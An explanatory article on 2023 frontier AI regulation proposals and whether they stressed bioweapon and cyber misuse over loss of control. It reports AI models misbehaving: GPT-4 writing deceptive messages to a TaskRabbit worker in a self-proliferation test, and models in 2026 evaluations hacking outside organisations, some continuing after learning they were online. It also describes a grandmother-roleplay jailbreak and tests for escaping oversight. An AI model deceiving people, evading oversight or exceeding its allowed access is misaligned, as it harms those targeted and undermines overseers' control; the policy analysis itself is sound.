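# The emphasis on biological and cyber misuse over loss of control in 2023 frontier AI proposals

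## What was frontier AI regulation in 2023, and what dangers was it meant to address?

Frontier AI regulation is a set of proposals, most of them from 2023, for binding safety rules for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments, AI companies and policy researchers drew them up in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. The proposals differed on licences, thresholds and much else, but they all addressed the risk that a future model might seriously endanger the public. They often illustrated this risk with people using AI to make biological weapons or break into computer systems. Critics have since argued that other dangers deserved more attention than these, including AI systems escaping human control, small groups using AI to seize power, and the discrimination and fraud to which AI was already contributing in 2023.

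### How "frontier AI" became something to regulate

Frontier AI models are foundation models, a term that Stanford University researchers introduced in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) for any model that learns from broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. One of their examples was OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (also called weights), the learned numbers that determine what a model does with its input. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, describes two phases of training. In pre-training, the model predicts the next word across an enormous body of text, and the training software adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on smaller, curated data so that it behaves more as the developer and users want. Abilities such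 as translating and writing code emerge from training instead of being programmed in, and developers find out what a model can do largely by trying it.

In 2023, most existing and proposed AI regulation dealt with particular uses, such as AI in law enforcement or safety-critical infrastructure, so it was poorly suited to foundation models, which have no particular use. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a white paper published that July, argued that rules for each sector were valuable but would probably miss some of the largest risks, because nobody can say in advance who will use such a model or for what. The paper had 24 authors from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

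The other reason was how fast AI was advancing and spreading. In a 2024 article with the same main title, *Frontier AI Regulation*, two of those authors, Anderljung and Korinek, recalled that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in under two months. They also cited an estimate that the computing power behind notable AI systems was growing 4.2-fold every year. On calculus questions, GPT-3.5 scored below most people, while GPT-4, released months later, scored around the human median. That improvement gave policymakers some reason to plan for models that did not exist yet.

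In their white paper, Anderljung and colleagues defined "frontier AI" as highly capable foundation models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Their four examples were enabling a non-expert to design and synthesise biological or chemical weapons, producing disinformation tailored to each reader, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. They wrote that the models on the market in mid-2023 did not yet appear to have such capabilities, and they explicitly based their case for regulation on a forecast.

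The word "frontier" had two meanings. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on the subject for two Washington think tanks in the summer of 2023, distinguished between them. It could mean the models at or beyond the current cutting edge, a group that changes every few months. Or it could mean every model above some level of risk, so a model would stay in the group long after its rivals had overtaken it. Toner and Fist thought the first definition more workable for regulation, and the UK government used a version of it for the summit. Under that definition, however, a model can stop counting as frontier even though it is as dangerous as before.

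### Three problems

Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons why models like these need rules of their own.

Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic or unscrambling words, have sometimes improved suddenly (researchers dispute how sudden these jumps are). Users also keep finding new abilities after release. GPT-3 had been widely available to researchers for nine months before anyone discovered that telling it to think step by step made it better at solving problems. A regulator who waits for someone to demonstrate a dangerous capability may therefore act too late. For this reason, the white paper recommends tests during training, before release and afterwards.

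It is hard to keep deployed models from causing harm. Developers add safeguards, such as refusals, filters and account checks, to stop a model from giving dangerous help, but users find ways around them. In April 2023 one user got ChatGPT to explain how to make napalm by asking it to play a dead grandmother telling a bedtime story. Safeguards have improved since, but the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at about 50% when they had ten attempts. As part of the same problem, Anderljung and colleagues also noted that developers cannot specify exactly what they want a model to do or make sure that it does it, a difficulty that exists even without a malicious user.

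Models also spread beyond their developers. Training a leading model in 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars, while running one cost very little, so far more people could misuse such a model than could build it. Rivals reproduce published results, often within a year or two, and thieves can copy the files. Some developers also release a model's weights openly, which lets anyone download its parameters, run them and alter them. Meta's language model LLaMA became openly available by accident. In February 2023 the company offered the weights to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted them on public websites. A developer cannot recall a downloaded model or watch what people do with it, and Anderljung and Korinek cited a study in which researchers stripped the safety filters from one of Meta's open models for less than $200. Open release has benefits, including cheaper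 access and independent research, and the white paper called it an important public good for most models, urging restraint only at the frontier. By late 2025 the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

Of these problems, only the spread of models is mainly about misuse, since the worry is that criminals and hostile governments will get hold of them. Surprising capabilities and unreliable behaviour are just as troubling in a model that does harm without anyone directing it to. The reasons given for regulation were therefore broader than the misuse examples cited most often.

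As remedies the white paper proposed safety standards, reporting duties that would let regulators see what developers were building, and means of enforcement that might extend to licences. Other documents came out before and after it in quick succession:

- May 2023: Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, propose testing models for dangerous capabilities.
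- July: Anderljung and colleagues publish their white paper, and seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House.
- September: the AI company Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early safety framework, that is, a company policy stating which capabilities trigger which protections.
- 30 October: President Biden signs an executive order that requires reports from developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations.
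- November: at the UK's summit, 28 governments sign the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI.
- December: the European Union reaches a provisional deal on its AI Act, with a special category for foundation models that pose "systemic risk", and OpenAI publishes a trial version of its own safety framework.

These are less independent than they appear in the list. For instance, seven people co-wrote both the May and July papers.

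### Misuse, accident and structure

An older scheme for sorting the dangers came from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). Most discussion at the time divided AI risk into misuse and accidents. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, as when a fraudster clones a relative's voice to ask for money. An accident is harm from a system behaving in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road and crashes.

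Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that this division missed a lot because it looks only at the last step before the harm. They added structural risk, which arises when a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. Their historical example was the European railways of 1914. On one prominent but debated account, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation and helped cause the First World War, although the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. A case closer to AI was the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, which looked like a failure of machine vision. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but that engineers had switched off its emergency braking because they worried that a jumpy car would compare badly with competitors' cars and were under pressure to impress a new chief executive.

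Earlier writers had spoken of accidents, but by 2023 those concerned with the most capable models spoke of misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. A small example is a recommendation algorithm that steers viewers towards extremist videos. Loss of control is a more serious situation, in which a system acts against its developers' or operators' intentions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. For example, an AI agent, a system that carries out long series of actions by itself, might copy itself to other computers and keep running after its operator tries to shut it down. The UK government wrote in 2023 that no system could yet do this. It also described a slower route, in which people hand over one decision after another until taking them back is too difficult. Loss of control can result from misalignment or from a person deliberately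 setting a system to preserve itself.

Structural risk received less attention. Shevlane and colleagues excluded it, arguing that testing a model reveals little about harms that depend on the society around it. That was reasonable for a paper about testing, but the omission becomes more serious if governments then base their rules on tests.

Two of the dangers in dispute lie at least partly in that territory. Concentration of power means that a small group, such as a company's leadership or a government, uses AI to gain power that others can no longer check. For example, a ruler might use AI to replace the police officers and officials who would have refused an unlawful order. Present harms are those that AI already causes, such as when a hiring system marks down applicants because of their sex or race. According to the UK government's paper, such bias can also count as an alignment problem,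 since the developers did not intend it.

### How to test for danger, and a test that went wrong

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help with, something that could cause severe harm. For example, an evaluator might test whether a model can break into a practice network. Shevlane and colleagues listed nine capabilities to look for, including weapons acquisition and "self-proliferation", and paired these tests with alignment evaluations, which test whether a model is inclined to use its capabilities harmfully. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming it was misused or misaligned. They defined extreme harm as damage on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, or comparable disruption of the social and political order.

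Capability alone is a poor measure of danger, though. A chatbot that recites an alarming procedure gives the user almost nothing if any search engine would turn it up in a minute. The relevant measure is uplift, or how much better people do at a task with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. Anderljung and colleagues adopted this standard in the white paper, where a capability is dangerous only if access to the model significantly raises the risk above what was attainable without it.

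In July 2026, a set of such evaluations showed how hard it is to separate the categories of danger. OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had hacked Hugging Face, a company that runs an online repository of AI technology, as Fatimah reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026). Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into outside organisations, none of which had noticed, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). The models had been told to find secret information hidden in another network, and that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm running the tests, they were in fact connected to the internet. The older models continued even after finding evidence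 of this, while the newest one stopped.

Anthropic reported no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and the company could correct the set-up afterwards, so this was far from a permanent loss of control. But the cyberattacks were real, and no human had ordered them against those targets. They belong under both cyber risk and control, and the confusion over the internet connection also makes them accidents in the older sense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) places cyberattacks under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions, which is a sensible way to arrange chapters but would divide this episode between the two. The concerns about AI hacking in a 2023 document may therefore not be limited to human hackers.

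### What "well aimed" would mean

The question of whether the emphasis on weapons and cyberattacks was well aimed contains at least four others, and the answers need not agree.

The main evidence on whether the danger was real is uplift, meaning how much more a model helps someone do harm than existing tools such as web search. There was very little of this evidence in 2023. The UK government conceded that studies of AI and laboratory science had not yet compared frontier models with ordinary web search, and experiments that did so came later. Because the proposals were largely about future models, finding the 2023 models harmless would not have settled whether the danger was real.

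It matters whether a danger was neglected as well as whether it was real, because new attention achieves more where no law, agency or industry is already addressing the problem. Anderljung and Korinek acknowledged that cyberattacks and the release of dangerous pathogens were illegal long before ChatGPT.

It is also unclear whether rules could reduce the danger. Duties on a few large developers do little about a model whose weights are already on thousands of hard drives, and some of the more promising measures do not involve regulating AI. For example, the white paper recommended that companies that make DNA to order screen those orders for dangerous sequences.

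The last test is what attention to these dangers displaced. Anderljung and colleagues meant frontier rules to complement work on the harms of existing systems. Toner and Fist favoured some regulation of the frontier, but warned that algorithmic discrimination, disinformation and job losses do not mainly come from the most advanced models, and that policymakers who looked only at the frontier would neglect them. This is probably the hardest of the four tests to apply, because it depends on what legislators would otherwise have done with their time.

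## Did the 2023 documents put weapons misuse ahead of loss of control?

The 2023 documents put weapons misuse ahead of loss of control, though by less than their choice of examples suggests. All seven of the main frontier AI documents that year mention loss of control or an ability closely tied to it, but most develop biological and cyber misuse further, with worked examples, government programmes and protective measures. Anthropic was a partial exception, because its published test for loss of control was more detailed than anything it had published on weapons.

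A policy document can mention a danger without affecting what anyone does, so it helps to ask four separate questions. Did the writers name loss of control? Did they define it precisely enough for two people to agree on whether a given model posed it? Did they run or propose a test for it? Did they require any action if a model did badly?

Few of the documents used the phrase "loss of control". They used "evading human control", "self-proliferation", "self-replication" or "model autonomy", which are not the same thing. A model that can copy itself to other computers would be hard to stop, but it might only ever copy itself when its operator tells it to. The table below includes such abilities under each document's own term.

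Two of the seven documents are research papers, one by Shevlane and colleagues and the other by Anderljung and colleagues. The White House published two more, the companies' voluntary commitments of July in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) and President Biden's October order, *Executive Order 14110* (2023). Another two are policies that companies wrote for themselves, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). The seventh is the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a short guide that gives the scope of the Bletchley summit. The last row of the table adds, for contrast, a framework that four US senators proposed in April 2024 in a letter on the website of the Office of Senator Jack Reed (2024).

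| Document | Loss of control named? | Defined? | Tested for? | Consequence of a bad result | Weapons and cyberattacks by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023 | Yes, as harm from misaligned models | Yes, through lists of abilities and behaviours | Early tests of self-proliferation; few of alignment | Advice to delay or stop | Same advice |
| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Yes, as "evading human control" | Briefly | Proposed, with methods still open | Proposed bar on deployment | Same bar, with all worked examples from biology |
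| White House commitments, July 2023 | Only self-replication | No | Companies promise to test | None | Same promise, more prominent |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Yes, under "autonomy and replication" | Yes | Yes, with sample tasks and a pass mark | Self-imposed pause | Same pause, tests unpublished |
| White House order, October 2023 | Yes, as evading "human control or oversight" | In one clause | Companies report tests of self-replication | Legal duty to report | Same duty, plus government programmes and a lower threshold for biology |
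| UK government, Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Yes, as one of two subjects | Loosely | General agreement on testing | None in law | Same agreement |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Yes, under "model autonomy" | Yes, at four levels | Sample tests without figures | Self-imposed limits on release and development | Same limits |
| Office of Senator Jack Reed, letter of April 2024 | Not among the four listed dangers | No | No | None | Proposed legal duty to guard against them |

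### Ability and inclination

The May paper comes closest to giving weapons misuse and loss of control equal weight. Of the nine capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to look for, two are cyber-offence and weapons acquisition. Others matter at least as much when nobody is misusing the model. "Situational awareness" includes a model's ability to tell whether it is being tested, which would help a misaligned system get past its overseers. "Self-proliferation" covers breaking out of the computer it runs on, earning money, and using that money to rent computing power and operate other AI systems.

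Tests of this last ability were already under way. ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. In the GPT-4 test, the team used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. OpenAI and its outside testers also tried GPT-4 on hacking and on buying certain chemicals. Researchers therefore didn't have to finish their work on weapons before working on loss of control.

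Testing of a model's inclinations lagged. Shevlane and colleagues wanted evaluators to find out whether a model pursues long-term goals that nobody gave it, seeks power, resists being shut down or can be drawn into colluding with other AI systems. They expected comprehensive tests of this kind to be the hardest to build. A model's statement that it doesn't object to being shut down is poor evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent it. A model that recognises a test might also behave well only until the test ends.

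Misuse is easier to test for in one respect. The human attacker supplies the bad intention, so the evaluator only has to establish whether the model's help is good enough. For loss of control, the evaluator also has to find out what the model tends to do across a huge range of situations, including some nobody has thought of. This difference probably explains much of the imbalance in the later documents, but it can't explain all of it, because some measures for biology required no testing of models.

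Anderljung and colleagues faced the same difficulty. Besides tests for dangerous capabilities, they asked for assessments of "controllability", meaning how reliably a model does what its user or developer intends. This broad category includes everyday failures, such as inventing facts, as well as the possibility that a model deceives its evaluators to escape oversight. They also suggested looking inside the model for the causes of its behaviour, reasoning that a model that tracks what a user believes and adjusts its claims to match may be able to manipulate that user. They called all this an open area of research.

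Their examples were much more lopsided than their list of dangers. They proposed four levels of risk, ranging from models that need no extra restrictions to models that a developer should not deploy and should consider deleting. They illustrated each level with an imaginary AI system, and all four examples come from biology. The first is a chatbot that can answer elementary-school questions, and the last is an assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture. A regulator could tell from these roughly where the levels divide for biology, but would have to guess where to put a model that is good at deceiving its overseers. They did recommend state-of-the-art alignment techniques to guard against deceptive models, but only among additional practices that they thought needed further development.

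### What the White House asked for

The July commitments are the weakest of the seven documents on loss of control and never use the phrase. In the introduction, the White House asked companies to assess "biological, cybersecurity, and societal risks". The more detailed list of subjects for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, covers chemical, biological and radiological risks; cyber capabilities; the effects of connecting models to tools and other systems; the capacity of models to copy themselves; and societal risks such as discrimination.

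Self-replication got one line, with no explanation of why it would matter. However, the commitments did not specify what a company should do if a model failed on any of the five subjects. They set no thresholds or penalties, and they applied only to models more powerful than any then released. Biology came first in the list, but companies were no more bound to hold back a model they found could help with a biological weapon than one they found could replicate.

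President Biden's order had the force of law until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In it the White House defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly applicable model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples of such tasks:

- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons;
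- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in software;
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

The last of these repeats the fourth example in the July white paper almost word for word. The definition omits the white paper's other example, personalised disinformation. It joins the three capabilities with "or", so in principle a model could qualify solely because it can evade control.

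Companies developing such models had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights, and how the models performed in red-teaming. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology issued testing guidance, their reports had to include the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, on software vulnerabilities, on influencing "real or virtual events" through software or tools, and on self-replication. The only one of the seven documents with legal force therefore applied the same reporting duty to self-replication, an ability tied to loss of control, as to weapons and hacking.

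The reporting duty was limited, though. In this interim period, a company that had never tested for self-replication or biological weapons risks would apparently have had no results to report on that risk. The reporting rules also didn't stop a company from releasing a model that did badly. The interim list of test results omitted evading oversight by deception, which was part of the definition.

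Biology received more emphasis in the compute thresholds, which decided who had to report. The general threshold of 10^26 computing operations matched a figure Anderljung and colleagues had suggested in a footnote as perhaps more than any model had used up to then. For models that learn primarily from biological sequence data, such as DNA, the White House set the threshold at 10^23, a thousand times lower. Owners also had to report any computing cluster theoretically capable of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would pass the general threshold in about twelve days and the biological one in about 17 minutes.

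The order went further than the white paper by bringing large biological models under the same reporting duty as general-purpose ones. Anderljung and colleagues had left narrow models out of their definition, even dangerous ones that optimise the virulence of pathogens, because they thought more targeted rules would suit them better. The order set no special threshold for models likely to evade control, and it is hard to see what the White House could have based one on. A regulator can check whether a model was trained on biological data, but in 2023 there was no comparable outward sign that a model would deceive its operators.

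The order's emphasis on misuse is stronger in the tasks it gave government agencies. One part deals only with CBRN threats, "with a particular focus on biological weapons". The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how AI might help people produce such weapons, and the Department of Defense had 120 days to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies. Other agencies were to draw up a system for screening orders of synthetic DNA, and organisations that fund life-science research would then require their grantees to buy from suppliers who used it. Another part covered cybersecurity, with yearly risk assessments for critical infrastructure and pilot projects to find flaws in government software. The order set up no such programme for evasion of control, although its general guidance on red-teaming could have covered it.

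### Where the companies went further

The two company policies treat misuse and loss of control more evenly than the White House texts do. Anthropic named two general sources of catastrophic risk: misuse, with CBRN and cyber threats as the examples, and "autonomy and replication". The second is close to a definition of loss of control, since it describes a system that spreads and perhaps acts against the intentions of its designers or users, even if nobody means to misuse it.

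The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A future model would reach level 3 if it either substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate by itself.

Anthropic published a provisional test for replication with five sample tasks, each of which would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. Each attempt could use up to about $1,000 of computing, and a model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries. Passing half the tasks would trigger the warning. Anthropic deliberately set this threshold low so that the warning would come before a model became dangerous, and it promised to run its evaluations every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective training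 compute. Four of the five tasks involved some form of hacking, credential theft or tampering, and the fifth was ordinary programming. The test for autonomy was therefore largely a test of cyber skills, which is another reason not to separate cyber misuse too sharply from loss of control.

Anthropic had published nothing as specific for weapons. It was working with biosecurity experts on threat models and tests but was not yet publishing them, and it acknowledged disagreements about which threats were realistic and how much extra risk should count. Publishing detailed tests for biological weapons is also risky, so the contrast doesn't show that Anthropic cared less about weapons misuse.

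Anthropic promised to pause training if a model reached level 3 before the required protections were ready, but those protections dealt more with misuse than with loss of control. The protections for storing the model were mainly defences against thieves, and those for releasing it were mainly defences against malicious users. Before release, for example, expert testers had to try and fail to get seriously useful help with CBRN weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic reasoned that a level 3 model would probably be unable to survive in the outside world or get past even simple security, whereas a thief could use it immediately. That seems fair for a model showing only "early signs" of autonomy. To detect trouble from the model itself, Anthropic would also monitor logs of internal use for unexpected attempts by AI systems to take real-world actions.

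Anthropic left the harder requirement for level 4, where it thought it might need an "affirmative case" that its models would not try to undermine its safety measures or cause a catastrophe by themselves. It offered this as an early guess, and promised only to define the level 4 capabilities and warning signs before training level 3 models.

In December OpenAI made "model autonomy" one of four categories to track, alongside cybersecurity, CBRN threats and persuasion. Each has four levels, from low to critical. A model would reach the critical level for autonomy if it could survive and replicate in the outside world with minimal instruction, get past existing security to steal its own weights, or carry out AI research entirely by itself. OpenAI wrote that a model that could replicate or escape would be very difficult to control.

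OpenAI applied the same limits to all four categories. It would release only models that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place, and would continue developing only those that scored high or below. It sketched five tests for autonomy and three for CBRN. In one of the autonomy tests, the model tries to break through the defences around its own weights. All the tests were illustrations, and most had "X%" in place of a result.

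Even in the autonomy category, OpenAI put misuse first. It said autonomy would let people carry out misuse on a large scale and adapt when someone tried to stop them, and only then mentioned models that escape or improve themselves. It also required "dependable evidence" that a critical-level model would not begin critical-risk tasks without explicit instructions, but did not describe what such evidence would look like.

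The companies could amend these promises themselves, and both have done so. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.1 by April 2026. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists long-range autonomy and autonomous replication among its "research categories", which are for capabilities that do not yet meet the company's criteria for tracking.

### What the Bletchley summit concluded

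The UK government chose misuse and loss of control as the summit's two areas of focus, so the agenda alone does not show that weapons misuse came first. But the government defined misuse more concretely, describing a "bad actor" whom AI helps with a biological attack or a cyberattack. It defined loss-of-control risks as those that "could emerge from advanced systems that we would seek to be aligned" with human values and intentions, but did not say what would go wrong.

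Each subject had its own session on the first day. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises the conclusions, which the UK published as host and not as its own policy. Josephine Teo, a minister from Singapore, chaired the session on loss of control. Participants concluded that current systems were "relatively easily controlled" because they needed a human to prompt them, generally failed when asked to plan over time towards a goal, and had limited ability to act in the real world. Participants expected future models to improve on all three.

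The session also concluded that current models posed no existential risk, meaning no threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. It was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human control, but there was not enough evidence to rule out such a threat from future models. This was a cautious assessment of 2023 systems, and it quickly became outdated, as break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during testing have since shown.

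Participants in the misuse session, by contrast, concluded that GPT-4 and similar systems already made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological or chemical weapons. The summary gives no evidence for this.

The more drastic remedies came from the session on loss of control, even though misuse was the more immediate danger. The misuse session called for urgent research, safeguards and government action. The session on loss of control suggested that greater restrictions on some aspects of frontier AI development, "or potentially even a pause", might be suitable in the near term. None of the other seven summaries mentions a pause.

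Neither misuse nor loss of control became subject to a legal duty. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing". Participating companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models, and several participants suggested that voluntary commitments would need a legal footing "in due course". Participants also discussed whether AI in critical infrastructure should have an infallible off-switch.

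### A proposal limited to weapons and cyberattacks

In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, two Republicans, a Democrat and an independent, proposed a permanent framework for the most extreme risks of AI. The charge that policymakers thought only about weapons and cyberattacks fits this proposal much better. In the letter from Reed's office, the senators proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to guard against "four extreme risks", the development of biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. The four risks did not include evasion of human control, which the White House had put into its definition of a dangerous model less than six months earlier.

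The narrow focus was at least partly deliberate. The senators wrote that their framework would add to proposals on other risks, not exclude them. The proposal's text, archived by AGORA as *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, is slightly broader than the letter because it refers to extreme risks "including" the four threats. Federal oversight would have covered hardware, development and deployment, and some of it could presumably have helped prevent loss of control. But the letter described a duty for developers to prevent four kinds of weapon, without a duty to keep their own systems under control.

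The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, objected to this the following month. In its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), MIRI praised the framework as one of the first in Congress to grapple directly with extreme risks. But it asked the senators to also cover the difficulty of controlling increasingly autonomous systems, which it thought could cause a catastrophe even when well-meaning people use them. The senators later turned their framework into a bill with a fifth sponsor, Maggie Hassan. The bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce, and the extreme risks it addressed were again chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats (Office of Senator Maggie Hassan, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation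 to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*).

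## Why did biological weapons become the leading example?

Biological weapons became the leading example in the first half of 2023, after a few early tests suggested that chatbots might help people make them. The evidence was limited, but legislators found this danger easier to understand than most other AI dangers, and governments already had treaties and agencies to deal with it.

### The first tests

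Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it asked specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear risks to try to get dangerous help from early versions of the model. OpenAI summarised the results in its system card, a report on risks that it published with the model. The testers concluded that GPT-4 could find information that was public but hard to track down, and explain it in terms a non-expert would understand. This would shorten the research of someone planning a weapon. OpenAI added that such a person would need more than information.

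At least one GPT-4 tester, Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, "didn't think it was that scary", as Gaulkin reported in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023). Kahn spent about ten hours with the model, mostly using a version without safety training, and looked for anything that made it much more dangerous than Google. Her tests dealt more with disinformation, hacking and the sabotage of military data than with biology. Nobody had rigorously compared research with GPT-4 and research without it, so the testing could not show how much time the model would save.

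In April Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, took a small black box to a meeting with White House officials. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024), it held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could have gone into a pandemic agent, and a chatbot had given him the recipe. Bloomberg's *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* reports that the demonstration alarmed the officials. However, the demonstration was a poor test of what AI adds, because Casagrande was already an expert.

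*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described a class exercise with non-experts at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Students and instructors without graduate training in science had one hour to find out whether chatbots could help someone cause a pandemic. They worked in three groups of three or four, each with one computer and access to several chatbots, including GPT-4. The chatbots named four viruses and pointed the groups to published methods and suppliers, and one group met no refusals.

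Soice and colleagues concluded from this that chatbots would make pandemic agents widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as scientists credibly identified them. The exercise can't support that conclusion. No comparison group used only the internet, and participants could also use search engines on their own devices, so there is no way to tell what the chatbots contributed. Nobody tried any of the laboratory work. The students had also heard experts talk about biological risks earlier in the course, which may have helped them ask the right questions.

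Soice and colleagues called the exercise qualitative and not rigorous, and they acknowledged that chatbots could not yet show a non-expert how to reliably cause a pandemic. They published anyway because they found the results worrying enough to justify precautions. They wanted outsiders to test large models before release, developers to leave the most dangerous biology papers out of training data, and suppliers to screen all orders for synthetic DNA.

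### Amodei's forecast

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July 2023. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), he sorted the risks of AI by when he expected them. The short-term risks included bias, privacy and misinformation. In the medium term, two to three years away, he thought AI might be good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse it for large-scale destruction, "particularly in the domain of biology". The long-term risks came from increasingly autonomous systems that people might struggle to control, including, at the extreme, a threat to humanity as a whole. He asked the senators to concentrate on the medium-term risks.

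Amodei based his forecast partly on a six-month study by Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts. The experts spent more than 150 hours on it, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety*. The study examined whether AI could supply the difficult steps in making a biological weapon that require specialist knowledge missing from Google and textbooks. Amodei testified that models at the time could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably".

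Amodei estimated that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chips were doubling in speed every one to two years, and that algorithms were becoming twice as efficient every year. Together, these rates multiply to roughly a six- to twentyfold increase each year. Extrapolating from these trends, he concluded that there was a substantial risk that AI could fill in "all the missing pieces" within two to three years unless developers put suitable safeguards in place.

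This was the weaker part of the argument, because fast growth in computing is a good reason to expect better models but doesn't show how much better a model must be to guide a novice through every step. The senators could not easily check the study either, since Amodei described its findings only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered private briefings. The secrecy was reasonable because publishing the details might have helped an attacker, but it meant the public had to rely almost entirely on Anthropic's account.

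The two to three years ended between July 2025 and July 2026. In March 2025, Anthropic's *Strategic Warning for AI Risk* reported that the company's latest model gave novices some help with weapons-related tasks, but that even the best plan from someone using the model contained mistakes that would have made the plan fail. Later that year, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the level 3 protections from its Responsible Scaling Policy. It called the protections a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons.

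Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had Claude without its safeguards scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors than those who had only the internet. However, these trials tested only written plans. Anthropic also ran a pilot in a real laboratory in 2024, with only eight people and fairly basic tasks, and saw no benefit from AI.

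Amodei was therefore broadly right about the direction of progress, at least for written planning. His stronger suggestion, that AI might supply everything a novice lacks, remains unproven. It would also be hard to refute, because he predicted only a "substantial risk", and only if developers failed to add safeguards. The leading American companies added safeguards, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that leading Chinese models, which anyone can download, did not appear to have the same protections. His condition therefore now partly holds. Scientists still disagreed that summer about how serious the danger was and how soon it might arrive, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026).

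### Why the example worked politically

Some writers on AI safety call a problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can easily understand it. Biological weapons had several advantages over the other dangers of AI in this respect.

Legislators in 2023 had just lived through a pandemic that killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, so they could understand why a deliberate pandemic would be terrible without knowing any theory of AI.

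Another reason is that the culprit in a biological attack would be human. The argument requires only that a few people want to commit mass murder but lack the skill, and that a chatbot might provide it. A senator can accept this without believing that a machine could have its own goals or deceive its developers. Amodei acknowledged in his testimony that the long-term risks "might sound like science fiction".

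Governments had spent decades building treaties and agencies to deal with biological weapons. Every country at the Bletchley summit belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing them. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, expected agreement on biological safety measures to be "reasonably easy to reach". Cyberattacks were a more awkward subject because American officials were very worried about hacking by China, which the UK had invited to the summit. The discussion there seemed to cover only attackers who did not work for governments.

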